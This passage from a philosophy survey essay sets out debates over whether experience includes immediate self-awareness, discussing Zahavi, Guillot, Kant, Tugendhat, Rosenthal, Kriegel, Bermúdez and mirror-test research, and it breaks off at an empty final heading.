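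Zahavi grants that much of this disagreement is over how minimal something can be and still count as a self. He keeps the word because he thinks it misleads people less than calling experiences "anonymous" or "unowned". That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the non-egological philosophers were wrong about anything. Dignāga could agree that the buyer's seeing of the blue pot appears to itself in a way that it appears to nothing else, and still deny that this amounts to a *seer*. Only someone who already accepts Zahavi's account of the self would conclude that the two kinds of view are the same.

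### Guillot's three relations

In *I Me Mine*, Guillot (2016) argues that Zahavi, Kriegel and many others move without noticing from the fact that a person is aware of her experiences in a way nobody else is to the claim that she is aware of *herself*, or of the experiences *as hers*. Guillot separates for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness partly by their logical form. In the table, *s* stands for a subject, such as the woman with the novel, and *x* for one of her experiences, such as the cramp.

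| Notion | Form | What the woman is aware of |
|---|---|---|
| For-me-ness | R1(*s*, *x*) | The pain |
| Me-ness | R2(*s*, *s*) | Herself |
| Mineness | R3(*s*, [R1(*s*, *x*)]) | The fact that the pain is hers |

R1 relates the woman to her pain, and R2 relates her to herself. R3 is more complex because it contains R1. For Guillot, the pain belongs to the woman in the relevant sense when she has the special awareness of it that R1 stands for. In mineness, she is also aware that she stands in this relation to the pain.

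The three differ in form, but they might still always occur together. Guillot's main argument develops her point about the table, which can appear to someone without that person appearing to herself. The person is one of the two things related, but it doesn't follow that she is aware of both, or of the relation. Guillot puts this in grammatical terms that Zahavi himself uses. In for-me-ness the subject is in the dative, as the one *to* whom the pain appears. Me-ness would require her to be in the accusative as well, as something that appears.

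A defender of Zahavi might answer that experience is a special kind of awareness, which always includes awareness of the person who has it. Guillot allows that this may be true, but says it would be a discovery about experience and would need evidence. It isn't part of what people mean when they say that a pain is "for" someone. In a footnote to *I Me Mine*, she mentions that Barry Dainton and Christopher Peacocke have each argued in detail that we can conceive of a creature that has conscious states but no awareness of itself.

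She is more cautious about the other possible entailments. Someone playing the piano may be aware of her fingers, her breathing and the tune without being aware of her *experience* of them, so me-ness may not entail for-me-ness. Even if she were aware of both herself and the experience, she might not be aware of how they are related, so me-ness needn't entail mineness either. Nor is it certain that mineness entails the other two, though it seems to. A person's awareness that a pain is hers might depend on information about herself that isn't conscious, just as seeing a piano as a solid object depends on information about flat surfaces, even though the piano doesn't also look flat.

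### When for-me-ness would be enough

Guillot considers two further assumptions that someone might use to infer the other notions from for-me-ness. One is that a person who has an experience is aware of all its properties, including its belonging to a particular person. She finds this assumption unattractive and knows of nobody who holds it. Seeing a chair doesn't make someone aware of everything about it, such as which carpenter made it.

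The other assumption is that the self is the experience, or some feature of it. Guillot concedes that on this assumption for-me-ness arguably entails me-ness, because awareness of the experience would be awareness of the self. She doubts that it would also entail mineness, since it is unclear how someone could own what she is identical with. But the assumption is controversial. People ordinarily say that they *have* experiences, and that some experiences they had years ago are now over. Many philosophers think that the self is an animal, a brain or a soul.

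The assumption therefore needs a defence. Guillot accuses philosophers who believe in a minimal self of arguing in the wrong direction, by taking for granted that being aware of an experience is being aware of oneself and then using this to support the claim that the self is a feature of experience. The charge is fair against anyone who reasons this way, but whether Zahavi does depends on what else he offers in support of the minimal self.

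### "Self-awareness" and "first-person access"

Guillot blames two ambiguous expressions for the confusion. One is "self-awareness", which can mean the awareness that anything has of itself or the awareness that a *self* has of herself. If an experience is aware of itself, there is self-awareness in the first sense, and it is easy to conclude that there is also self-awareness in the second.

"First-person access" is ambiguous in a similar way. It properly means access that only the subject has, but it also suggests access *to* the subject. Guillot finds this ambiguity in Kriegel's 2004 argument that people have first-person knowledge only of experiences they are aware of *having*. His reason was that a person who has a mental state un-self-consciously is not aware of it at all, and so has to infer that it exists. But someone might be aware of a pain without being aware of herself, which is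 the possibility the argument was supposed to rule out. This gap is easy to miss because "aware of having" can mean either aware that the pain is occurring or aware that *I* have it.

Guillot makes a similar complaint about Zahavi and Kriegel's joint paper. They argue that a person can say straight away, and without surprise, what she is experiencing because she was aware of the experience all along. Guillot finds this convincing. But they add that for-me-ness is also the basis of the capacity for first-person thought, at least in creatures with the right concepts. Guillot replies that awareness of an experience would explain how people know it is occurring, but that something more seems necessary to explain how they can think about *themselves*. She suggests that me-ness and mineness are better candidates.

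Guillot is right that there are two claims here. If the woman was aware of the cramp all along, that would explain why she can easily report a cramp. But her report also contains the word "I", which awareness of the cramp doesn't obviously explain.

### What a cat's fur justifies

Although she rejects these arguments, Guillot thinks that ordinary experience probably does include all three kinds of awareness. Suppose that she strokes a cat and feels its silky fur. She argues that this experience justifies her in making four judgements:

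1. The cat has silky fur.
2. An experience of silky fur is occurring.
3. I am present.
4. The experience is mine.

She thinks the justification is *immediate*, meaning that it doesn't depend on her having justification for any other belief. Forming the judgements may take concepts and some thought, but if someone asked for her reason, she could only point to the experience. So something in the experience must support each judgement. She concludes that ordinary experience makes people aware of the experience, of themselves, and of the fact that it is theirs.

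To show that the support comes from what the experience is like, Guillot imagines someone with "super-blindsight", who has learned to form beliefs about objects in her blind area without consciously seeing them. She could notice such a belief and infer from what she knows about her condition that she must be perceiving something, but her justification for ascribing the perception to herself would be indirect. A sighted person differs from her only in having conscious visual experience, so Guillot argues that this experience must provide the sighted person's immediate justification.

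*Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* raises two main objections, the first of which concerns the comparison with the cat's fur. Even if touching the fur justifies the belief that it is silky because the person is aware of it *as* silky, it doesn't follow that she must be aware of the experience *as* hers. Her awareness of the fur is perceptual, and she normally attends to it, while the awareness of ownership would have to be of another kind and wouldn't require attention.

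The second objection is more damaging. The person with super-blindsight doesn't consciously see the object, so the simplest explanation of the difference is that the sighted person's perception is conscious. The perception of the person with super-blindsight lacks for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness, so the comparison can't show which of them a sighted person's justification depends on, and for-me-ness might be enough.

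The third and fourth judgements also have explanations that don't mention what experience is like. Nobody can think "I am present" without existing, and perhaps nobody can introspect anyone else's experiences. It is debatable whether such facts can justify a judgement when the person isn't aware of them. But Guillot's argument works only if they can't, and she doesn't show that they can't. She insists that others need an argument for moving from for-me-ness to mineness, and she provides one herself, but it isn't strong.

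### Zahavi's reply

Zahavi agrees with Guillot that the three notions differ, but denies that he confused them. He points out that he used "mineness" as a synonym for "for-me-ness", and that treating words as synonyms is an error only if one has given them different meanings. Others use "mineness" as he does. Mark Rowlands, for instance, says that people experience objects "minely", meaning only that the objects appear *to them*.

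Zahavi then argues that Guillot's view is more extravagant than his, because she attributes more self-awareness to ordinary experience. She finds for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness in ordinary experience, while he thinks all three occur together only rarely, when people reflect. Given her definitions, he doesn't think ordinary experience includes me-ness or mineness. Someone running to catch a bus is focused on the bus and isn't aware of her experiences as belonging to her.

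Third, he argues that Guillot has overlooked one of her own distinctions. She recognises that "self-awareness" can mean an experience's awareness of itself, a sense common among Buddhist philosophers and in the Heidelberg School, and he thinks for-me-ness plainly involves self-awareness in that sense. He adds that he and Strawson have both argued for identifying the self with something in experience, so it is unfair to suggest that they merely assumed it.

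The reply about terminology only partly succeeds. Guillot quotes Zahavi's 2005 claim that an experience is given, "at least tacitly", as *my* experience. An earlier version of his encyclopedia article with Gallagher referred to "the fact that it is *I*" who am having the experiences. These phrases suggest mineness in Guillot's sense, so her reading was reasonable. The corresponding passage in the current version mentions only for-me-ness. In *Self and Other* (2014), which Guillot doesn't cite, Zahavi had already distinguished the minimal notion from a richer feeling of familiarity with one's own thoughts, which he accepts people can lose.

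But Zahavi also changes the meaning of Guillot's terms. He takes me-ness to require that a person appear to herself as an *object*, at least at the margin of her attention, and mineness to require that she be "thematically" aware of the experience as hers. Guillot does call the self an "object" of awareness, but she seems to mean only that it is what the awareness is of. Her definition of mineness doesn't require a person to attend to the ownership of her experiences. If the runner could be aware of herself without attending to herself, she may still have me-ness while her attention is on the bus.

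### How much of the dispute is about words

The claim that every experience is given as mine can mean two things. The first is that every experience appears to the person who has it in a way that it appears to nobody else. Guillot and Zahavi both accept this, and Guillot thinks it might be true by definition. The second is that a person is always aware of her experiences *as her own*. Neither of them accepts this if mineness is defined as Guillot defines it. Guillot thinks mineness may be missing in some psychiatric conditions, and Zahavi thinks it is missing whenever someone runs for a bus. Strawson also rejects this kind of mineness.

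Their disagreement about me-ness is also partly verbal. Zahavi thinks me-ness is rare if it requires the self to appear as an object, but universal if it requires only that a person be aware of herself in some way, because he identifies the self with the subjectivity of her experience.

Their main real disagreement is over that identification. Zahavi gives two reasons for the identification besides those Guillot criticises. First, if the self were entirely separate from experience, someone could permanently lose all consciousness and remain a self as long as her body or brain survived, which he finds counterintuitive. Second, it would be unclear how anyone could pick out a particular body or brain as *herself*. He relies on Shoemaker's argument about recognising oneself to conclude that self-awareness can't begin with an object.

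The first reason isn't very persuasive, because most people think they continue to exist during dreamless sleep, when there is no experiential self on Zahavi's account. The second is better, but it supports a conclusion about how people are aware of themselves, not about what they are. Perhaps a human being is an animal even if she can be aware of herself without first encountering herself as an object.

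Other philosophers accept much of Zahavi's description of experience but reject the minimal self. Nešić's *I Am Mine* (2023) argues that pre-reflective self-awareness points to a subject that is a substance, the kind of owner Zahavi wanted to avoid. Slors and Jongepier's *Mineness without Minimal Selves* agrees that people have an intimate familiarity with their own thoughts and feelings, but explains it by how well these fit the rest of an "embodied biography". A cramp might then feel like the woman's own partly because it fits how she has been sitting. If such different theories are compatible with the same description, the description alone can't show that the self is a feature of experience.

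The identification also affects what someone can express by thinking "I". The woman who thinks "I am in pain" may also think "I slept badly" and "I promised to phone my sister", and she means the same person each time. First-personal givenness can't sleep or make promises. Zahavi accepts this, and says that the minimal self is only one dimension of a self that also has commitments, emotions and a history. But then the cramp makes the woman aware of at most one dimension of what she calls "I". Her thought "I am in pain" is about the whole person, so it does more than put into words what was already present in the pain.

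## The view that self-consciousness begins with attributing states to oneself

Some philosophers think that the woman becomes aware of herself only by ascribing the pain of the cramp to herself, or at least by being able to. In their view, there is no simpler kind of self-awareness that comes from just feeling the cramp. Kant and his successors came to this view by asking what it takes to think and reason, and higher-order thought theorists came to it by asking what makes a pain conscious. For Kantians, the self-ascription is a thought that the woman could express by saying "I am in pain", while for higher-order theorists it is a thought that she usually doesn't know she has.

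### Kant's "I think"

To notice that the pain began in the middle of a chapter, the woman has to think of the pain and the reading together. If one person had felt the pain and another had read the chapter, neither could have noticed this. Kant concluded that a person's experiences belong together only if she can take them all to be hers. Otherwise, he wrote, he would have "as multi-coloured diverse a self as I have representations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He called this kind of self-consciousness *apperception*.

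This is why Kant held that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. If she had a representation that she couldn't think of as hers, it would be impossible, or at least "nothing for me". As Sartre stressed, she only has to be able to think of it as hers. P. F. Strawson, the British philosopher who revived Kant's argument in the 1960s, wrote that experiences in a single consciousness require only "the possibility of self-consciousness". But an unused ability is not an awareness of anything, so Sartre and Zahavi can both accept Kant's principle.

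Zahavi would disagree with Kant over where the ability to attribute experiences to oneself comes from. Zahavi thinks a person can call a pain hers because it already appeared to her in a first-personal way. Kant thinks she can do so because she actively combines her representations, and the "I think" expresses this activity. Susan Hurley raised a difficulty for the view that "I"-thoughts themselves unite experiences. Such thoughts are "just more contents", so something would have to unite them with the other experiences. The difficulty is smaller for Kant, since he thinks the activity of combining unites experiences.

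Kant also distinguished the consciousness *that* I am from knowledge of myself. He wrote that in thinking "I think" he is conscious "only that I am", not of himself as he appears or as he is in himself. Knowing an object also requires an *intuition*, in which the object is given, and he agreed with Hume that no intuition presents the self as an object. People learn about themselves through "inner sense", which presents a series of passing states. A person can follow her moods and pains through an afternoon without finding out what sort of thing has them. Kant thought that philosophers who claimed to prove that the soul is a simple substance had noticed that the "I" in "I think" doesn't stand for several things, and had mistaken this for knowledge of an object.

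Aquinas made a similar distinction, but he thought the mere presence of the mind was enough for someone to be aware that she exists. Kant insisted that the consciousness that I am is a *thinking*. Immediate self-awareness is meant to involve no concepts or thought, so Kant isn't describing an example of it.

### Tugendhat on knowing that I am in pain

Ernst Tugendhat, a German philosopher who taught at Heidelberg alongside Henrich, thought that the Heidelberg School had made self-consciousness mysterious by describing it badly. Henrich had asked how a subject can know that the thing it is aware of is itself. In *Self-Consciousness and Self-Determination* (1979), Tugendhat replied that self-consciousness is knowing *that* something is the case, rather than standing in a relation of knowing to oneself. A self-conscious person knows a proposition of the form "I am in state F", which is about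 a human being, not about an ego that has to recognize itself.

Tugendhat compared "I" with "she". If a woman says "I am in pain" and her friend says "She is in pain", either both are right or both are wrong. The friend has to go by evidence such as a wince, but the woman doesn't have to go by anything. Tugendhat concluded that the two know about the same thing in different ways. A person who says "I" doesn't pick herself out, though she understands that others can pick her out. P. F. Strawson had argued in 1959 that "is in pain" makes sense only if one can apply it to a range of individuals, so nobody could ascribe pain to herself without being able to ascribe it to others.

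This account explains more simply than Zahavi's minimal self how the person who is in pain can be the one who promised to phone her sister. It explains less clearly how she knows that she is in pain. Tugendhat followed Wittgenstein's suggestion that a child learns to say "I am in pain" in place of crying, which would explain why she needn't observe herself first. But this works poorly for "I was thinking about my sister", which doesn't replace any natural cry. A child who cries is also already feeling something, and members of the Heidelberg School say that this feeling must already be familiar with itself, or the regress that worried Fichte would begin. Tugendhat can answer that the child is simply in pain, and isn't aware of herself until she can think that she is in pain.

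### Rödl and Boyle against adding layers

On Tugendhat's account, a child could have the same pains before and after she learned to think "I". Sebastian Rödl and Matthew Boyle, contemporary philosophers influenced by Kant, think this ability changes the rest of her mental life.

Rödl's *Self-Consciousness* (2007) is mainly about belief and action. If someone asks a woman whether she believes her train will be late, she thinks about the train and doesn't inspect her own mind. Rödl explains this by arguing that a rational creature's believing something and her knowing that she believes it are the same state. She doesn't first have the belief and then notice it. Likewise, someone crossing the road to post a letter knows what she is doing because she is doing it for that reason.

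Boyle contrasts two pictures of human beings. On the *additive* picture, people perceive and want things just as other animals do, but can also monitor and regulate their perceptions and desires. On the *transformative* picture, which he prefers, rational creatures perceive and want things differently from other animals. In a 2016 paper, he asks why, on the additive picture, a person would think "I am hungry" and not "it is hungry". If reason only supervised an animal that perceived and desired without it, the supervisor would have no obvious basis for thinking of that animal as "I". Christine Korsgaard's description of human desire illustrates the transformative picture, since she writes that people experience an inclination "not as a force or a necessity but as a proposal", which they may accept or turn down.

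Rödl and Boyle both think that people can be aware of what they are doing without stopping to reflect. Boyle takes up Sartre's idea of a consciousness that is aware of itself without being its own object. But both reject the idea that this awareness is a more basic level of mind that adults share with babies and dogs.

Dionysis Christias accuses Zahavi of treating the minimal self as a separate layer beneath an adult's concepts, reasons and commitments. He objects that this self is so thin that its connection with them becomes hard to understand. He adds that people use concepts without first monitoring themselves, so a life shaped by concepts needn't be reflective.

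Christias has found a real gap in Zahavi's account, since first-personal givenness doesn't explain how anyone comes to think "I promised". But filling the gap may not require giving up the idea of a basic self-awareness that doesn't depend on concepts. Someone who has learned to read can hardly see a printed page as mere shapes, yet she sees it with the same eyes as before. Concepts could likewise change much of an adult's experience and still leave it with something in common with a baby's.

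Christias's own proposal, which he takes from Kant and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, distinguishes *sentient* from *sapient* self-consciousness. The sentient kind consists of non-conceptual states that people may need science to discover in themselves. Sapient self-consciousness is having a role in giving and asking for reasons, somewhat as being a pawn is having a role in chess. He admits that this seems to split the self in two, but answers that the halves have a practical unity. People who learn about habits they absorbed without noticing, such as racial stereotypes, can act better by their own standards. That may be a good reason to connect the two kinds, but it doesn't show that they were already united.

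Rödl's and Boyle's view is most convincing for beliefs and intentions, because people can have reasons for them, whereas the woman can't have reasons for having a cramp. Shoemaker tried to extend the argument to pain. He said that a rational creature in pain will want to be rid of it, and that she must believe she is in pain to act on this desire. But the woman shifted her leg without looking up from her page, as a dog might have done. Hilary Kornblith similarly points out that animals change their beliefs when they get new evidence, without reflecting on what they believe.

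### What makes a pain conscious

David Rosenthal, an American philosopher, has developed higher-order thought theory since the 1980s. Kantians mostly take it for granted that the woman feels her pain, whereas Rosenthal wants to explain what it is for her to feel it. The argument in Rosenthal and Weisberg's *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2008) goes roughly as follows.

1. Mental states can occur without being conscious, as they do in blindsight.
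2. If someone is wholly unaware of being in a state, that state isn't conscious. A conscious state is therefore one that its subject is aware of being in.
3. People become aware of something either by perceiving it or by thinking of it as present.
4. The woman doesn't perceive her pain with an inner sense. Perceiving involves sensory qualities, as seeing involves colours, and her awareness of the pain adds no qualities to those of the pain itself.
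5. So her pain is conscious because she has a thought that she is in pain.

The thought that makes someone's pain conscious must be "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric", according to a definition that Raymont (2005) quotes in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*. She must actually have the thought, not merely be inclined to have it. She must affirm that she is in pain, because wondering whether she is wouldn't make her aware of it. And it must not seem to her that she inferred it from evidence. If she learned from a brain scan that she was angry, her anger wouldn't become conscious in the relevant way.

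The thought has to be about *her* because being aware of someone else's pain doesn't make that pain conscious. The thought normally isn't conscious. To be aware of it, she would need a further thought, that she is thinking that she is in pain, and people have such thoughts only when they introspect. Gennaro (1991), in *Does Consciousness Entail Self-Consciousness?*, therefore separates self-consciousness from introspection. In his sense, the woman is self-conscious as soon as the cramp is conscious, but she introspects only if she turns her attention to it.

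Rosenthal and Weisberg support the theory with the example of wine tasting. Two wines may taste the same to a beginner but different once she has learned some words for tastes. They reason that if new concepts can make her experience finer, thoughts could also be what makes it an experience at all. This doesn't follow, because thoughts could refine an experience without being what makes it one.

The second step of the main argument is also less decisive than it seems. If Galen Strawson is right that to feel a pain is already to be aware of it, the woman can be aware of her pain without perceiving it or thinking about it.

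The woman might think that she is in pain when nothing is wrong with her foot and she is in no state of pain. Rosenthal and Weisberg accept that it would then be for her exactly as if she were in pain, because what an experience is like depends on how the higher-order thought represents it. Critics find this absurd, since a pain that doesn't exist can hardly be conscious. Sebastián, in *Being Self-Involved Without Thinking About It*, replies on Rosenthal's behalf that "conscious state" can mean either the state the woman is aware of being in or the state that gives her an experience, which is the higher-order thought. In this case she has only the thought. This removes the contradiction, but it also shows how large a role Rosenthal gives self-attribution, since an unconscious thought about herself would be enough to make her foot seem to hurt.

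### How the thought refers to its thinker

Mach could have thought "that man is tired" while looking at his reflection without making his own tiredness conscious. So the higher-order thought must be *de se*. Giving it the content "whoever is thinking this very thought is in pain" might ensure this, but the thinker would then be aware of the thought as well as the pain, and the thought would be conscious after all.

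Rosenthal avoids this by leaving the identification out of the thought. As Sebastián explains, the thought represents a particular individual as being in pain, and the woman is disposed, if the question comes up, to identify that individual as the thinker of the thought. She needs no earlier acquaintance with herself. She also needs no special object to be acquainted with, because the self in question is just the creature that "walks, talks, sleeps, and eats", as Rosenthal puts it in *Awareness and Identification of Self*. People still feel that a single inner self lies behind their experiences. Rosenthal's explanation in *Unity of Consciousness and the Self* is that each higher-order thought makes a person conscious of herself in a way that seems immediate, and she assumes that these thoughts are all about the same self.

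One consequence is that even "I am in pain" involves an identification, which could in principle be mistaken. Rosenthal accepts this and suggests that people with dissociative identity disorder may actually make such mistakes.

Sebastián thinks requiring this disposition is too demanding even for adults. To identify the individual in the thought as its thinker, the woman would need to be able to become aware of the thought. She could do that only through a further thought about herself, which would require a disposition of its own, and so on.

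Sebastián also objects that Rosenthal's theory makes it impossible for two people to have exactly similar experiences. If David and Miguel both see the same shade of red, David's higher-order thought represents David as seeing it and Miguel's represents Miguel. The thoughts differ in content, and Rosenthal holds that this content determines what the experience is like. Rosenthal could reply that the experience doesn't depend on which person the thought represents. He would then have to explain why this part of the content has no effect when the rest determines what the experience is like. Sebastián prefers Lewis's account of *de se* belief, on which David and Miguel ascribe the same property to themselves and so have thoughts with the same content. This seems a good solution, and a higher-order theorist could adopt it.

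### Kriegel's self-representing states

Kriegel agrees with Rosenthal that a conscious state is one that its subject is aware of, but he doesn't think this awareness requires a second state. On his view, the woman's pain represents something wrong in her foot and also represents itself, and this makes it conscious. Franz Brentano held a similar view in the nineteenth century, and Dignāga's claim that seeing blue has two appearances is also similar.

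The view that a conscious state represents itself fits better with the impression that awareness of a pain is part of the pain. It also rules out awareness of a pain that doesn't exist, since a state has to exist to represent itself. The woman's self-awareness would also be conscious, whereas on Rosenthal's account it normally isn't. Kriegel expresses this kind of awareness as "I am self-consciously thinking that *p*" and introspection as "I am self-conscious of my thought that *p*".

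Rosenthal and Weisberg object that a doubt and the awareness of it must be separate states. Someone who doubts that it will rain isn't affirming that it will, but to be aware of the doubt she has to affirm that she is in doubt, and they hold that no single state can involve both attitudes. They also cite experiments by Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard which suggest that people become conscious of their mental states slightly after those states occur. That would be odd if the awareness were part of the state. The argument about doubt depends on a rule for counting mental states that Kriegel needn't accept. The argument about timing is better, though a state that lasts for a while could start to represent itself only after it has begun.

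Sebastián separates theories on which the content of an experience is something like "this state represents red" from those on which it is "I am seeing red". Kriegel needs the second kind of content if conscious pain is to involve self-attribution, because a state can represent itself without representing the person who has it. He says that conscious states also implicitly represent that person. Guillot's criticism applies here, because this further claim needs its own support. Without that claim, Kriegel's view is non-egological, and self-attribution comes later.

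### Pain without the concept "I"

Newborn babies scream when a nurse pricks their heels for a blood test, and most people believe that it hurts them. But a newborn doesn't seem able to think "I am in pain", which requires a concept of pain and a way of thinking of oneself as oneself. If conscious pain depends on such a thought, either newborns have more sophisticated thoughts than they appear to have, or their pain isn't conscious.

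Kantians are in a better position here, because they can say, as Tugendhat can, that babies feel pain but aren't self-conscious. In a 1789 letter to his former student Marcus Herz, Kant imagined being an animal without apperception. His representations could still follow one another in an orderly way and affect his feelings and desires, but he wouldn't know that he had them. Kant's claim about unity is harder to defend because, as Tim Bayne points out, infants and animals seem to have unified streams of consciousness too. A dog that hears a tin open and runs towards the smell of meat has connected a sound with a smell, apparently without being able to attribute either experience to itself.

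Boyle and Rödl can accept that dogs feel pain because they think a rational creature's awareness differs in kind from a dog's. But every rational adult was once a baby who could not yet think "I". Children learn to do this gradually, so if learning it changes their pains in kind, we would expect some account of how. And if a baby's foot can hurt before she can attribute states to herself, the Kantians need a reason for thinking that an adult's pain depends on that ability. The reasons they give mostly concern belief and action rather than pain.

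Rosenthal, by contrast, holds that babies and animals have higher-order thoughts that use a very simple concept of themselves. In a passage that Sebastián quotes, he says that they distinguish themselves from everything else and have no other way of referring to themselves. Mach could think of himself both as "I" and as "that man", so he needed a special way of thinking to keep the two apart. A creature with only one way of thinking about itself doesn't need this.

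Sebastián answers that some animals do have another way. Dogs bark at their reflections, and there is evidence that dogs and ravens can attribute mental states to others. A dog might therefore take the animal in the mirror to be angry without realising that it is itself the angry one. It is uncertain whether dogs attribute anything so definite to a reflection, but if they can, Rosenthal's reason for thinking that they don't need a *de se* concept fails.

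*Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2025) tries to explain why babies would have higher-order thoughts. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. Neither sight nor hearing can represent this connection, so the baby needs a simple thought that one type of sensation goes with another. Rosenthal thinks such thoughts represent the baby as having those sensations, which would make the thoughts higher-order. Many animals have to learn similar connections.

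But a baby could learn the connection by associating the face with the voice, without ever thinking about its sensations. Rosenthal replies that the baby has access to faces and voices only through the sensations they cause. That seems true, but it doesn't show that the baby thinks about those sensations. The woman has access to the characters in her novel only through the print, yet her thoughts are about the characters. Even if the baby did think that one sensation goes with another, thinking that *it* has them would be a further step.

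Rosenthal explains awareness of thoughts differently. He believes that children become aware of their own thoughts by learning to talk about them. They hear adults say what people think and learn that being inclined to say "It's raining" goes with thinking that it is raining. Creatures without language would then have conscious sensations but no conscious thoughts. Rosenthal considers this an advantage, since people are confident that dogs feel pain but unsure whether dogs have conscious thoughts.

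He also discusses an experiment that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995. They tested three macaques whose left visual cortex had been surgically removed, leaving them with something like blindsight on the right. The monkeys had learned to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus appeared. In some trials they could instead touch a separate spot that meant "nothing there". When a stimulus appeared on the affected side, they touched this spot if it was available, and otherwise often touched the correct place. They never chose "nothing there" for a stimulus on the healthy side. Similarly, human patients with blindsight deny that they see anything and then guess correctly.

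Rosenthal infers that the monkeys saw consciously on the healthy side. This is reasonable, and it counters the claim that no experiment could distinguish conscious from unconscious seeing in an animal. But it doesn't show what the difference is. A monkey might choose "nothing there" because it has no thought that it is seeing something, or because the damaged side of its visual system gives it too weak a signal. Only the first explanation supports higher-order thought theory.

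### Bermúdez's paradox

José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued in 1998 that explaining self-consciousness entirely through "I"-thoughts is circular. He called this the *paradox of self-consciousness*. If self-conscious thoughts are the ones people express with "I", then to understand them we have to explain what it is to master the word "I". But someone who has mastered it uses it to refer to herself *as herself*, not just to whoever she happens to be, and that is the ability we wanted to explain.

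A 1975 example from Elizabeth Anscombe shows why the last point matters. She imagined people who each have the letter "A" printed on the inside of their wrists and use "A" to report the actions of the person whose wrist it is. Every speaker's "A" refers to that speaker, just as "I" would. But these people may be describing their own actions as they would describe anybody's, without realising that they are the ones acting. If we add that they must use "A" to refer to themselves as themselves, we have assumed self-consciousness.

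The circle also makes it hard to see how a child could learn the word "I", because a child who couldn't yet think of herself as herself would have nothing to attach the word to. Bermúdez concluded that there must be first-person representation that doesn't require concepts or language. Babies and animals could have it, and children could build on it when they learn to say "I".

He found it mainly in perception and bodily awareness. The psychologist James Gibson had argued that seeing one's surroundings always brings information about oneself. As a person walks forward, the scene seems to stream outwards from the point she is heading for, so she can see where she is going. Her hands, unlike a ball rolling away, can't shrink below a certain size in her visual field. The sense of where one's limbs are also provides such information, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that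 it is guaranteed to be about the person who receives it.

This helps with the objection about babies, but a philosopher who adopts it is no longer saying that self-consciousness *begins* with attributing states to oneself in thought, because something simpler comes first. I also doubt that everything Bermúdez describes is awareness *of oneself*. John Campbell suggests that vision may present a wall simply as ahead, without representing anyone whom it is ahead of. Similarly, a thermometer gives information about the temperature at its location without representing that location. And even if a baby is aware of its body and position, it may not be aware that it is in pain, which is what a higher-order theorist would need.

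### What mirror tests measure

Psychologists have used mirrors to look for the beginnings of self-consciousness. In the first such test, published in 1970, Gordon Gallup gave four young chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after a few days they used it to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red marks on their faces with a dye they could neither feel nor smell. When they woke, they took no interest in the marks until he brought back the mirror, and then they touched and rubbed them. Two chimpanzees that had never used a mirror didn't do this, and neither did the monkeys he tested.

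Beulah Amsterdam independently devised a version of the mirror test for children and published it in 1972. She put a spot of rouge on the faces of 88 infants between three and twenty-four months old and watched them in front of a mirror. From about six months, many treated the reflection as a playmate. Sixty-five per cent of those between twenty and twenty-four months recognised themselves. Later studies have generally found that children start to pass the test between eighteen and twenty-four months.

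The mirror test measures something more specific than self-attribution. If passing it marked the beginning of self-attribution, higher-order thought theory would imply that children feel no conscious pain for the first year and a half of their lives. But to pass, a child has to work out that the face in the mirror is in the same place as her own, and she has to care about the mark. Mach could think "I" and still mistook his reflection for a schoolmaster. Culture also seems to matter. Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported in 2011 that only two of 82 Kenyan children between eighteen months and six years old passed a version of the test. Many of these children were old enough to talk about themselves, so their failure can't show that they lacked a concept of themselves.

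Passing the mirror test also leaves open whether an animal thinks about its own mental states. A chimpanzee that rubs its forehead has connected what it sees with its own body, which Mach seems not to have done on the omnibus. But it may have recognised only that this body is the one it moves and feels, without thinking of itself as a subject that sees or hurts. Higher-order theorists need evidence of thoughts about mental states, but the chimpanzee may be thinking only about its body.

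Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos reported in 1997 that newborns less than a day old turned their heads towards an experimenter's touch on the cheek about three times as often as towards a touch from their own hand. So, as Rosenthal says, babies distinguish themselves from other things in some way almost from birth. But when a baby touches its own cheek, it feels the touch in its hand as well as its face. It could respond to that difference without having any thought about whose hand or face it is.

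## The view that ordinary experience contains no awareness of itself

Some philosophers think the immediate self-awareness debated so far doesn't exist. While the woman reads, she follows the story and her foot hurts. Later she thinks "I am in pain". They see no reason to add an immediate awareness of the pain or of herself between the pain and that thought.

### Martin's lavender bush

One argument for this view starts from what people find when they examine their own perceptions. In *The transparency of experience*, Martin (2002) describes looking at a lavender bush at the end of his street. When he turns from attending to the bush to reflecting on what it is like to see it, no inner object takes its place. He learns what his experience is like by continuing to look at the bush. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that anyone who tries to examine a sensation of blue seems to find only the colour,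 as if the sensation were "diaphanous", but he thought that one could make out the sensation by looking attentively enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) divides the usual statement of transparency into two claims, that introspection reveals the things a person perceives and that it reveals nothing else. Only the second threatens immediate self-awareness, and it is doubtful. If someone looking at a snow-covered churchyard takes off her glasses, the churchyard looks blurred but doesn't seem to have changed. She seems to notice something about *how* she sees it.

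Transparency is also a claim about introspection, whereas immediate self-awareness is supposed to be there before anyone introspects. Kriegel argues that this awareness lies at the edge of consciousness and can't survive there once a person attends to it, so introspection is bound to miss it. Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, reply that attending to something at the edge moves it away from the edge but doesn't destroy it. That seems right, since a reader who starts to notice the pressure of her chair still feels the pressure.

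Howell and Thompson rely on a weaker claim, that people aren't directly aware of their experiences *as* experiences before they reflect. This is plausible, but Dignāga could accept it, because he thought the buyer's awareness of seeing the pot involves no concepts, so the buyer needn't be aware of the seeing as a seeing.

Feeling a cramp is a harder case for transparency than seeing a bush, because it is less clear what a person with a cramp could be aware of other than the pain. Howell and Thompson say that pains hurt us, but that how they feel does not include *our* being the ones they hurt. A person with a sore wrist grabs it without having to work out whose wrist hurts. If Howell and Thompson are right, the pain has neither me-ness nor mineness in Guillot's sense, but it could still have for-me-ness.

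### Answering at once

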